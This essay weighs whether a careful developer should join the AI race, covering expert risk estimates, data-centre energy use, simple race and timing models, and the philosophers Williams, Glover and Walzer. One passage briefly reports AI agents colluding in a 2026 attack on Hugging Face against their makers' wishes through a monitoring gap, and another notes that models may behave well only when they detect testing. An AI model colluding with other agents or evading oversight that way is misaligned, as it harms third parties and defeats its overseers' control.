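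Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He also hopes that AI will compress a century of progress in biology into a decade. He thinks which outcome we get depends on what developers and governments do. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that he, Altman and Musk have all mentioned estimates of about 10–25% and kept building AI. All three can cite the risk of unscrupulous rivals as a reason to continue.

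Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of the framework that the others share. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which was enormously important but took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect AI to spread only as fast as people and institutions can change, however quickly the models improve.

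Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies could control AI with the audits, monitoring, limited permissions and emergency shutdowns they already use for unreliable machines and employees. They don't think control depends mainly on giving AI the right values. They worry more about misuse, inequality and the concentration of power, and they warn that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power further.

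Some experts doubt that competition always rewards recklessness. Uber sold its self-driving car unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, after a car dragged a pedestrian along the street in 2023 and the company withheld details from regulators. The more cautious Waymo survived. This is a good counterexample to the idea of an inevitable race to the bottom, but it comes from an industry in which accidents are visible, local and easy to trace. If an AI helped someone start a pandemic, companies would learn the danger of recklessness only after far greater harm.

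Both sides can cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as evidence. The agents worked together against their makers' wishes, which is what Hinton and Bengio fear. But the gap in OpenAI's monitoring was the sort of ordinary lapse that Narayanan and Kapoor think companies can learn to prevent.

### Why experts disagree

The simplest explanation for the disagreement would be that some experts don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), by Field, describes a survey of 111 AI experts who fell into two groups. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources. The least worried experts were the least familiar with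 such concepts.

Field suggests that better explanations of the basic ideas would help. They might, but the survey can't show that learning these ideas makes people worry, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about them. The two groups also had a good deal in common, since 78% of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

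A small experiment suggests that information alone won't close the gap. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them study and debate the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 for weeks. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it, and by the end each side could describe the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of the probability fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' stayed close to 0.1%.

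The same people's estimates were much closer on a longer timescale. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes involving AI, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics thought powerful AI would arrive more slowly and that people would have time to notice and fix problems.

LEAP's experts also estimate that the risk by 2050 is five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. Recent evidence supports the people who expected rapid progress. In spring 2026, the median expert thought that by the end of the year AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours at the time. Before the survey closed, METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's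 Mythos model.

Experts who agree about how fast AI will advance can still disagree about how institutions will respond. Some of LEAP's forecasters expect a smaller disaster to frighten governments into acting before anything kills a tenth of humanity, while others don't. The median expert gave a 50% chance that America, Britain or the European Union would stop the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended Claude Fable 5. This didn't meet the survey's condition because the model had already been released, but it showed that a government could act within days. It involved only one government and one company, though, and a global response to a warning would be much harder to achieve.

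About half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). An expert who says 5% may be nearly as unsure as one who says 20%, and a debate between confident optimists and confident pessimists leaves out most of the experts in between.

Many AI researchers also have other worries. In 2024 a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 of them. It was the largest such survey at the time, though AI Impacts notes that only 4% of those invited responded. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when the team asked an open question about concerns, 3% of researchers mentioned existential risk, while more mentioned malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). This is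 consistent with the survey by Grace and colleagues, because someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still name misinformation first, since it is already happening.

The London survey also found that researchers who believed that AI as capable as people was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to expect more benefits than risks (Tech Brew, 2025). The argument about unscrupulous rivals begins with the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway, and people who already favour fast development may find that claim easier to believe. People may also try to make the best of something they consider inevitable.

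### Electricity, water and emissions

AI's effects on the environment are easier to measure than the chance of extinction, though the forecasts still vary widely. In *Energy and AI*, published in April 2025, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It expected this to more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours, or just under 3%. Its scenarios for 2035 range from 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours. AI causes much of the growth, but the figures also include ordinary computing such as video streaming and office software.

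Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but they used about 22% of Ireland's in 2024 and roughly a quarter of Virginia's in 2023. Residents of those places may therefore face higher bills or new power lines even if the global effect is modest.

The agency estimated that generating electricity for data centres emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or half a percent of the world's emissions from energy. It expected 300 million tonnes by 2035 in its central scenario and 500 million if AI spreads faster.

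Water use is harder to estimate. The agency estimated that the world's data centres consume about 560 billion litres a year, rising to around 1,200 billion in 2030. Only about a quarter of the current total is for cooling, and most of the rest is for producing the energy they use. Yet Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres alone indirectly consumed about 800 billion litres in 2023 through their electricity. This exceeds the agency's current total for the whole world, probably because the two teams count different amounts of water for power generation, especially evaporation from reservoirs behind dams. Even the larger figure is tiny compared with what farms use, but a data centre in a dry area can still strain the local supply.

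A 2025 study in *Nature Sustainability* by Xiao and colleagues covers only AI servers in the United States. It projected that each year between 2024 and 2030 these servers would add 24 to 44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and use 731 to 1,125 billion litres of water.

However, AI could also help avoid emissions, for example by running power grids more efficiently, cutting energy use in factories or planning better routes for lorries. The following table compares the main estimates and their assumptions.

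| Estimate | Amount per year | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| IEA: data centre emissions in 2035 | 300 million tonnes, or 500 million with faster growth | Current policies and industry plans |
| IEA: emissions that existing uses of AI could avoid in 2035 | About 1,400 million tonnes | Widespread adoption, which current policies don't ensure |
| Stern and colleagues (2025): emissions that AI could avoid by 2035 in electricity, food and cars | 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes | Governments actively steer AI towards cutting emissions |
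| Xiao and colleagues: possible cut in the footprint of American AI servers | Up to 73% of emissions and 86% of water | Better locations, more efficient servers and cleaner electricity |

Only the first row describes the path the world is on. The agency said there was no momentum behind the adoption on which its larger figure depends, because companies lack data, skills and incentives. It also warned that cheaper energy services could lead people to use more of them. For instance, people may travel more if self-driving cars make travel easier. AI also helps companies find and extract oil and gas, and none of the three estimates of savings fully subtracts this effect.

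The estimate by Nicholas Stern and colleagues, in the journal *npj Climate Action*, depends even more on policy. It assumes that AI speeds up the spread of products such as electric cars and meat substitutes. If a government also taxes petrol and subsidises batteries, it is hard to tell how much of the resulting drop in emissions is due to AI. In the estimates, the possible savings are several times larger than the expected emissions. But companies are already building the data centres, while most of the savings depend on laws and investments that don't yet exist.

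The Delphi panel was more pessimistic about the environment than one might expect from the agency's figures. Its experts gave environmental harm from AI a 12% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030, even with pragmatic precautions. The low threshold may again be part of the reason. At $190 of damage per tonne of carbon dioxide, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate, the current emissions of all data centres cause about $34 billion of harm a year, or more than $100 billion over three years. An expert who added up costs this way could reach the threshold without expecting AI to change the climate noticeably.

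How much pollution a given amount of computing causes also depends on who does it. xAI wanted to open its Memphis data centre quickly, so it ran gas turbines without air-pollution permits, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need them. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines in 2025, near neighbourhoods that already had poor air. The county later allowed 15. A developer that waited for a grid connection or paid for cleaner power could have trained a similar model with less pollution, but would have started months later.

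## How do the stakes change the choice between building and holding back?

A careful developer that joins the AI race may end up leading in place of someone more dangerous, but it may also make everybody go faster. Four numbers are enough for a rough comparison of these effects:

- q is the chance that the careful developer ends up in the lead if it joins.
- d is the chance that its place would otherwise go to a less careful developer.
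- r is the chance of a catastrophe under a less careful leader.
- c is the chance of a catastrophe under a careful leader.

Joining helps only if the careful developer leads and a less careful one would have led in its absence, so it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by q × d × (r − c). Nobody has measured these numbers, but if, for illustration, q is 0.3, d is 0.5, r is 0.4 and c is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Joining makes the world safer only if the extra racing it causes raises the chance of a catastrophe by less than that.

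A little more racing would cancel this gain. Suppose the leader is equally likely to be careful or careless without the careful developer, so the chance of a catastrophe is 30%. If that developer joins, the chance falls to 27%. But if everyone then has less time for safety work, and this makes a catastrophe a ninth more likely under every leader, the chance returns to 30%.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure on racing developers into impatience, disregard for the harm a disaster would do to others, and the contest for the prize. Of these, another strong competitor probably increases the contest most. Fear of a disaster might not restrain the other developers. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a catastrophe hurts both players equally whoever causes it, so neither protects itself by letting the other deploy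 first, and the size of the catastrophe therefore has no effect on when they deploy.

A developer also can't freely choose q, its chance of leading. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the gain to 6 points, but the developer would have to spend more and release models sooner, which gives rivals more reason to hurry. A developer content with second place speeds up the race less, but it seldom leads.

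The formula leaves out any good the developer does when it isn't in the lead, such as publishing safety methods that its rivals adopt. If those methods cut the risk under careless leaders from 40% to 38%, they would add another 0.7 percentage points to the gain in the first example.

### How the main positions change the numbers

| View | q | d | r | c | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
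| First example | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 3 points |
| Nobody can control superintelligence | 0.3 | 0.5 | 99% | 98% | 0.15 points |
| AI is ordinary technology | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2% | 1% | 0.15 points |
| Only the controller's character matters | 0.3 | 0.5 | 80% | 10% | 10.5 points |
| The likely replacement is nearly as careful | 0.3 | 0.1 | 40% | 20% | 0.6 points |
| Competition wears down the developer's care | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% | 30% | 1.5 points |
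| A whole country decides | 0.8 | 1 | 40% | 20% | 16 points |

The gain is equally small for someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone and for someone who thinks it almost certainly won't, so neither has much reason to join for the sake of safety. The optimist may still want to build AI for its benefits, while the pessimist will want everyone to stop.

The case for building is strongest for people who think AI will do what its owner wants and that the danger is a cruel owner. But the values of r and c then depend on who estimates them. If American and Chinese leaders each put the risk at 80% under the other's control and 10% under their own, both will see a large gain from joining the race. At least one of them is wrong, but both speed up the race by joining.

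The argument is also stronger for a country than for a company. Anthropic's most likely replacements are OpenAI and Google, so either d is low or the gap between r and c is small. The 16-point figure for a whole country depends on the assumptions that Chinese developers would be much less careful than American ones and that America could not slow them down through an agreement.

### Does delay cost lives?

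Powerful AI could also save lives, and if so, people would die because of a delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching would then raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that AI kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%. If AI extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

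People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. The following table gives the wait that maximises life expectancy in Bostrom's model.

| Chance that AI kills everyone if launched now | Wait if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year | Wait if it cuts the risk by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

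In this model, about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. If a year's wait cuts a 50% risk by a tenth, it removes 5 percentage points and saves more lives than it loses. The same cut to a 5% risk removes only half a point, which is too little to make up for the deaths. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when it has reached about 19%.

That is a very high risk to accept, and it results partly from an assumption that overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, but most people alive today are young enough to survive a short wait. The 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.76% of the world's population a year, less than a third of the rate in the model. At the real death rate, the same reasoning favours waiting until the risk falls to about 6%, or slightly more as today's population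 ages.

In Bostrom's more elaborate models, safety research can speed up once a superintelligent system exists, because researchers can study the system and use its abilities. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. The best plan is then often to develop superintelligence quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

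Pausing at the end of development requires either an agreement or a lead over rivals, and Bostrom says any lead is only a few months. If several developers rush to the final stage together, none of them can slow down there without being overtaken. He also warns that a badly designed pause could shift work "towards less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states", or into military projects with less public oversight.

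The strongest reply to the surgery comparison is that the patient has other treatments. Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, calls "now or never" a false dichotomy. He would put more effort into gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI built for narrow medical tasks. He would also preserve the brains of people who die in the meantime, so that later medicine might revive them. Nobody knows whether revival is possible, but the other treatments don't depend on it. Bostrom agrees that the prospect of effective anti-ageing medicine could make it sensible to wait much longer, perhaps 50 years, but he doesn't estimate how likely we are to get that medicine without superintelligence.

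The same issue arises with economic growth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) describes his earlier finding that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI both speeds up growth and reduces mortality. In *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's earlier model to include growth that would happen without advanced AI, and found a weaker case for accepting high risks.

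Bostrom's calculation also leaves out the possibility of a bad ruler. A commenter under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that AI could trap large numbers of people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than killing them. Suppose that 1,400 years under a tyrant are as bad as 1,400 good years are good, and that launching AI carries a 20% chance of killing everyone. Then launching now is better than never launching only if the chance of such a tyranny is below about 39%. Who controls the AI therefore matters more if people live longer.

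The stakes may also give some leaders a personal reason to hurry. Bostrom notes that old and sick people gain more from an early launch because they may not live to see a later one. An ageing dictator or chief executive might accept a risk that would be foolish for almost everyone else.

For a developer deciding whether to join the race, the benefits of speed are usually small compared with a difference in safety. If joining brought a cure for all causes of death forward by six months, it would save about 31 million lives, or 0.4% of the world's population. In the first example, this would raise the added risk that joining could justify from 3 percentage points to about 3.4. The same speedup would matter much more in the ordinary-technology case, where the gain in safety is only 0.15 points.

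### Do future generations count?

The usual reply to the argument that delay causes deaths is that a delayed benefit can still arrive, while extinction is permanent. This is true for humanity as a whole, but the people who die during the delay never get the benefit. How much the reply matters depends on whether only people alive today count.

If only people alive today count, one percentage point of extinction risk equals about 82 million expected deaths, roughly as many as happen worldwide in 16 months. Removing that point of risk would therefore justify delaying AI by about 16 months, even if AI could otherwise end all death at once.

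The answer changes if we count everyone who might ever live. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and 1% of a billion years is 10 million. On this view, waiting a decade or a century loses little if it makes survival even slightly more likely. This conclusion applies to utilitarians who want to maximize total well-being, whoever has it. Bostrom thought that utilitarians who care mainly about people who already exist would have to balance safety against speed.

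Bostrom's 2026 paper takes that narrower view and leaves future generations for later work. In the discussion under the paper, he says he would not argue that this view is correct overall, only that it may be part of a more plausible one. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom replies that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, since a developer such as Amodei could read the paper as encouragement. Haggstrom also thinks most people would refuse to accept even a small risk of human extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence.

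It is hard to tell how much people care about distant generations. Another commenter points out that governments plan for nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years. Bostrom answers that governments spend far more on current citizens and leave large debts to the next generation. A study by Schubert and colleagues, also raised in the discussion, found that people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when simply asked about it. They were more likely to do so if first asked to think about its long-term consequences. Most people probably give the future some weight, but less than their own families.

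Even utilitarians who count every future life need a further assumption to favour delay. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says they could argue, for instance, that AI systems won't be conscious in a way that matters morally. If those systems could live good lives, a strict utilitarian might value a future full of them even without humans. Most people would still regard the loss of humanity as a disaster, which suggests that they care about more than total well-being.

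In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government can't use the argument from future generations to guide policy, because it would justify reducing existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied to current citizens, already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

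Jones reaches a similar conclusion. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per person. He then allows for the chance that the spending won't work. In his main example, with a 1% risk over ten years, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. Spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the cases he tries, even when he gives no weight to future generations. The exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

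The exact percentages depend on Jones's assumption about how much spending improves safety. He also assumes that someone will develop AI, so his result gives governments a reason to fund safety research no matter who is ahead, but it doesn't show whether a careful company should join the race.

A developer's own values affect the risk it should be willing to take. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety methods may therefore not always reduce the danger, because they could tempt someone to launch who would otherwise have waited, as in the model of Stafford and colleagues. A less scrupulous leader might be as good at engineering as a careful one and still launch earlier.

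### Choosing when experts disagree a hundredfold

Suppose one expert puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 20% and another at 0.2%. Worried and sceptical forecasters were even further apart than this after weeks of debate in 2023.

The two experts could still agree on whether a careful developer should join the race. If every risk in the first example were a hundred times smaller, joining would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 0.3% to 0.27%. Extra racing would still cancel the gain if it made AI a ninth more dangerous. Whether joining improves safety depends on the percentage by which a leader's care reduces the total danger and the percentage by which another competitor increases it. Tests of safeguards and studies of how rivals respond to new models can provide some evidence about both, even if nobody can settle the chance of extinction.

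The choice between speed and delay depends much more on the size of the risk. The next table shows how much of the risk a delay would have to remove to prevent more deaths than it causes. The table counts only living people and assumes, in favor of speed, that AI would otherwise end all deaths immediately.

| Delay | Deaths in the meantime | Share of a 20% risk it must remove | Share of a 0.2% risk it must remove |
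|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.4 million | 0.15% | 15% |
| 90 days | 15 million | 0.9% | 93% |
| 1 year | 62 million | 4% | More than all of it |

A two-week delay for a useful test could be worthwhile whether the estimate is 20% or 0.2%. A year's delay is easy to justify at 20%, but impossible to justify at 0.2% unless future generations count or AI's benefits would arrive more slowly.

A decision-maker who can't tell which expert is right can average their estimates. With equal weight on each, the risk is 10.1%, and a year's delay has to remove about 7.5% of it. If the pessimist has only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the average is still 2.2%, 11 times the optimist's figure. Forecasters sometimes use the geometric mean instead, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together. Here it is 2%, but it is the wrong average for counting expected deaths because it gives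 too little weight to the case in which most of them happen.

Averaging experts' estimates gives alarming ones a lot of influence, so somebody could distort the result by naming an extreme number. Each expert's weight should depend on their arguments and record. The same applies to people who promise extreme benefits, such as 1,400-year lives.

New evidence about the risk can be more useful than a better estimate of its average. One of Bostrom's models starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 50%. The AI then fails each test with a probability equal to the true risk. One pass lowers the average to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. After three passes it is still about 9%, even with safety work reducing the risk between tests. The best policy is to launch early if the AI keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, so nobody has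 to choose a launch date in advance.

Tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Bostrom adds that tests are little use unless decision-makers will act on the results. A company that expects to loosen its rules when a rival pulls ahead may learn that its AI is dangerous and launch it anyway.

For that reason, Carlsmith wants governments and companies to create the ability to slow down before they agree that slowing down is necessary, which he calls "building the brakes". Chip registers and inspectors would be a modest waste of money if the optimist is right, but if the pessimist is right, there might be no time to set them up later. Carlsmith thinks opponents of restraint who admit that some realistic scenarios require it are in effect saying that "our plan is to die" in those scenarios.

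Holding back AI development can also be dangerous. Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint is that it could concentrate power, particularly if one institution both stops AI development and decides when it may resume. Approving a new system safely may require countries to share secret methods, and whoever controls the approvals could favour their own projects. Bostrom fears that the controls could become totalitarian, or that a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban. A government that sets up such controls therefore needs to decide who can overrule the people in charge of them and how a pause would end.

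## Is it right to build something dangerous because someone worse would?

Even if a careful developer would make a catastrophe less likely by joining the race, it might be wrong to join. Many people believe there are things nobody should do, even to prevent someone else from doing something worse. Philosophers argued about this long before anyone applied it to AI, and one of their best-known examples involves a chemist.

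### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams invented the case of George, a chemist, which appears in *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged version of his argument. George has just finished his doctorate. He is in poor health and can't find work, so his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the job will then go to someone without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

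Utilitarians, who judge an action by its effect on everyone's total well-being, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive later. Williams also imagined a traveller called Jim, who comes to a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty innocent villagers. The soldiers' captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought the utilitarians were probably right that Jim should do it, but it bothered him that they found the answers in both cases obvious.

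Williams thinks people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. If George turns down the job, his rival will make the weapons, but it would be misleading to say that George made them through his rival. Utilitarians don't make this distinction. Pomona College's course notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explain that the utilitarian doctrine of "negative responsibility" makes people answerable even for what others do.

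Williams connected this to integrity, meaning the unity between a person's deepest commitments and actions. George has built part of his life around opposing such weapons. If he must drop that commitment whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best consequences, it is hard to see how he was ever committed to it.

Utilitarians have several replies. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford argued that any plausible morality asks people to set aside their commitments in an emergency. A utilitarian can also count George's opposition to chemical weapons as valuable, because it may influence how he votes and what he campaigns for over several decades. He should then give it up only if taking the job would do a great deal of good. The harshest reply is that someone who lets others die to avoid doing something he finds wrong is being self-indulgent.

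That last reply is hard to answer when everyone's life is at stake, and a company's sense of itself surely matters less than their survival. But Williams's idea of commitment is useful for judging a company's promises, such as the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped. If a company will reconsider a promise whenever its rivals speed up, that promise is not a commitment in Williams's sense, and outsiders have little reason to rely on it.

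### If I don't do it, someone else will

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, examined George's kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He began by pointing out that somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer, a gas chamber supervisor or a police torturer, so if "someone else will do it" excuses the weapons chemist, it seems to excuse them too. Yet anyone who, like Glover, judges actions mainly by their consequences will find the excuse difficult to refute.

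Some versions of this argument rest on a mistake about small harms. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. They feel guilty, so when they return a week later, each bandit takes only one bean from each of the 100 plates. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit decides he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. In the same way, an AI company can't excuse its part in a race by saying it speeds up the others only slightly.

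George's excuse is better than the bandits'. The village would have more food if one bandit stayed at home, but the laboratory would hire another chemist if George refused. Glover therefore looks at the side effects of George's choice. George could do something more useful elsewhere, whereas his rival might not look for useful work. If George refuses on principle, weapons research may become slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. If he accepts and secretly works as slowly as he can, he will have to deceive people for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

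Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. Much depends on how many people would notice a refusal, and Glover points out that one by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have mattered enormously. Williams likewise thought George's position too private to set a precedent.

Glover criticizes people who refuse to take part in evil no matter how much harm their refusal does to others. He retells Dostoevsky's story of a wicked old woman whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire by an onion, the only thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off because it is her onion, and it breaks. Glover thinks someone who let nineteen people die to preserve his own integrity would be making a similar mistake. We can admire a man who can't bring himself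 to shoot a prisoner and still think he should have shot him.

Glover also considers what would happen if everyone accepted his way of thinking. Most people favour themselves when they weigh consequences. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), the notes for another class on the same course, describes the danger that people would rationalise terrible behaviour by telling themselves it made no difference. Glover accepts that people may sometimes have to keep a correct moral view secret. AI developers can't keep their argument about unscrupulous rivals secret, because they have already made it in public, and any developer can use it.

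### Doing the right thing and being guilty of it

Glover and Williams both ask whether George should take the job. The American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, argues that a person can be right to do something and still be guilty of a wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry of that name traces it to Machiavelli.

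In Walzer's main example, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, and although he believes that torture is always wrong, he orders his men to torture a captured leader who probably knows where the bombs are. Walzer thinks the politician may have been right to give the order but has committed a moral crime and should know it. He writes that we know the moral politician "by his dirty hands", because a man who was only moral would have refused to give the order, and a man who was only a politician would pretend he had done nothing wrong.

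This is much how some AI developers see themselves. They say they would prefer a slower and safer world, and that they are doing something regrettable because the alternative is worse. But Walzer distrusts leaders who do terrible things and then tell everyone how much they suffer for it. Nobody can check such suffering, and the leader "himself fixes the price he pays". Walzer thinks other people should sometimes set the penalty. At the moment, a developer that builds dangerous AI can expect to become very rich, however reluctantly it does so. A penalty for an AI company could be strict liability for accidents or a legal limit on what its owners can earn.

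Walzer's politicians also act for the people who elected them, and he thinks an elected leader may have no right to keep his hands clean. The rest of us probably have a right to avoid jobs in which we might have to do terrible things. A chemist or engineer who turns down a job at an AI company is using that right, and so is a founder who decides not to start one.

### How an AI company differs from George

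George would slow down the research by taking the job, because he is less keen than his rival, but a frontier AI company usually speeds up its field by adding another competitor. The case for taking the job would be much weaker if George had to invent better weapons than anyone else to influence how people used them.

George needs the money to feed his family, but he isn't going to make a fortune. The founders and early employees of a leading AI company may make one, so there is more reason to doubt their judgement than his.

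George doesn't recruit anyone either, but a company with a reputation for caution attracts people who would otherwise have refused to work on dangerous AI, perhaps including many of Anthropic's employees. This puts careful people where they can influence the technology. The company's scruples also help it hire talented engineers and build more powerful models.

Some differences favour the company. Unlike chemical weapons, which are made to hurt people, AI could cure diseases. George can do little except work slowly, but the head of an AI company can set safety rules, publish research and press for new laws. These powers are a good reason to think a careful company could do more good than George, though it could also do more harm. A single safety researcher deciding whether to join such a company is in a position much closer to George's.

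### Risking everyone's life without asking

Mowshowitz writes that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should obviously stop unless they have "a damn good reason" to continue. He calls building it "deontologically evil", meaning that it breaks a moral rule whatever good may come of it, though he says he doesn't generally believe in such rules. One explanation for why it is wrong is that the developers are gambling with the lives of about eight billion people who never agreed to the risk.

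People constantly impose small risks on others without asking. Every driver might kill a pedestrian, but the risk from one journey is tiny, and elected governments decide who may drive and how fast. Nobody would let someone drive to work if the trip had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone in town.

A better reply from defenders of careful developers is that the public faces the danger anyway. If other companies are going to build powerful AI, a careful one that joins them may reduce the risk to everyone. Someone who faces a 30% chance of dying because of other people's choices would presumably prefer 27%.

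However, someone can act in people's interests without having their permission. A surgeon must normally ask a patient first, even when the operation is clearly a good idea. In Jim's case, the villagers understand the captain's offer and beg Jim to accept it. AI companies can't show that the public has given them similar permission, and Pew found far more Americans worried about AI than excited by it.

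An elected government could supply some of the missing consent by deciding whether companies may build such systems and under what conditions. It couldn't consent for people in other countries, but its decision would still mean more than a decision by a company's directors. The objection is therefore strongest against a private company that decides for itself to enter the race.

It is harder to accept that building such a system would be wrong whatever others did. If a careful developer could cut the danger from 90% to 10%, most people would probably want the developer to go ahead, and many would think it wrong to refuse. Glover similarly objects to absolute prohibitions in general, arguing that we can't know what disasters they would oblige us to accept until somebody lists them all and explains what to do when two of them conflict.

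### If everyone thinks they are the good ones

Buterin bases his objection to racing on the Golden Rule and on Immanuel Kant's version of it, which Buterin sums up as treating others in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. Children learn that evil means being selfish at other people's expense. Buterin thinks unselfish people can also do wrong, by forcing their idea of justice on others who hold a different one just as sincerely. He suspects that most human conflicts are like this, and says that such people can look just like selfish ones from the outside.

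Suppose five companies each believe they are the most careful, and all follow the rule that the most careful company should race. All five will race, and at least four of them will be wrong about themselves. Even if one is right, its confidence can't prove it, since the other four are confident too.

Glover was sceptical of asking "what if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how you describe the action. It would be disastrous if every company raced, but it might be fine if companies raced only when they really were more careful than rivals who refused to stop. The trouble is that a company can only act on its belief that it is more careful and that its rivals won't stop, and Buterin's point is that nearly everyone will believe this.

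In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith gives a different reply, that holding back achieves nothing as an example to developers who won't follow it. He is answering the argument that, if the race is like a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would be better off if all held back, each developer should act as it wants all the others to act. In his view, some developers, and some who might join them later, aren't reasoning this way and appear to intend to charge ahead whatever anyone else does. Glover made the same point about a country that disarms alone while its enemies keep their weapons.

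This answer is good when rivals can't be influenced. It is much less convincing for the leading American companies, since Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's call to pace the frontier. They may not have meant it, but a company that says its rivals will never hold back should first test that claim by making them an offer they would have to accept or refuse in public.

### Can people who profit from the argument judge it?

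In another of Walzer's examples, a candidate who could win an election by making a corrupt deal wonders whether he is tempted for the campaign's sake or for his own career. AI developers have the same reason to doubt themselves. If careful people must build powerful AI, these developers get money, influence and some of the most interesting work in the world. Carlsmith says it is easy to give a bad version of the argument, in which the rivals are an excuse and the speaker just wants "to be part of the action".

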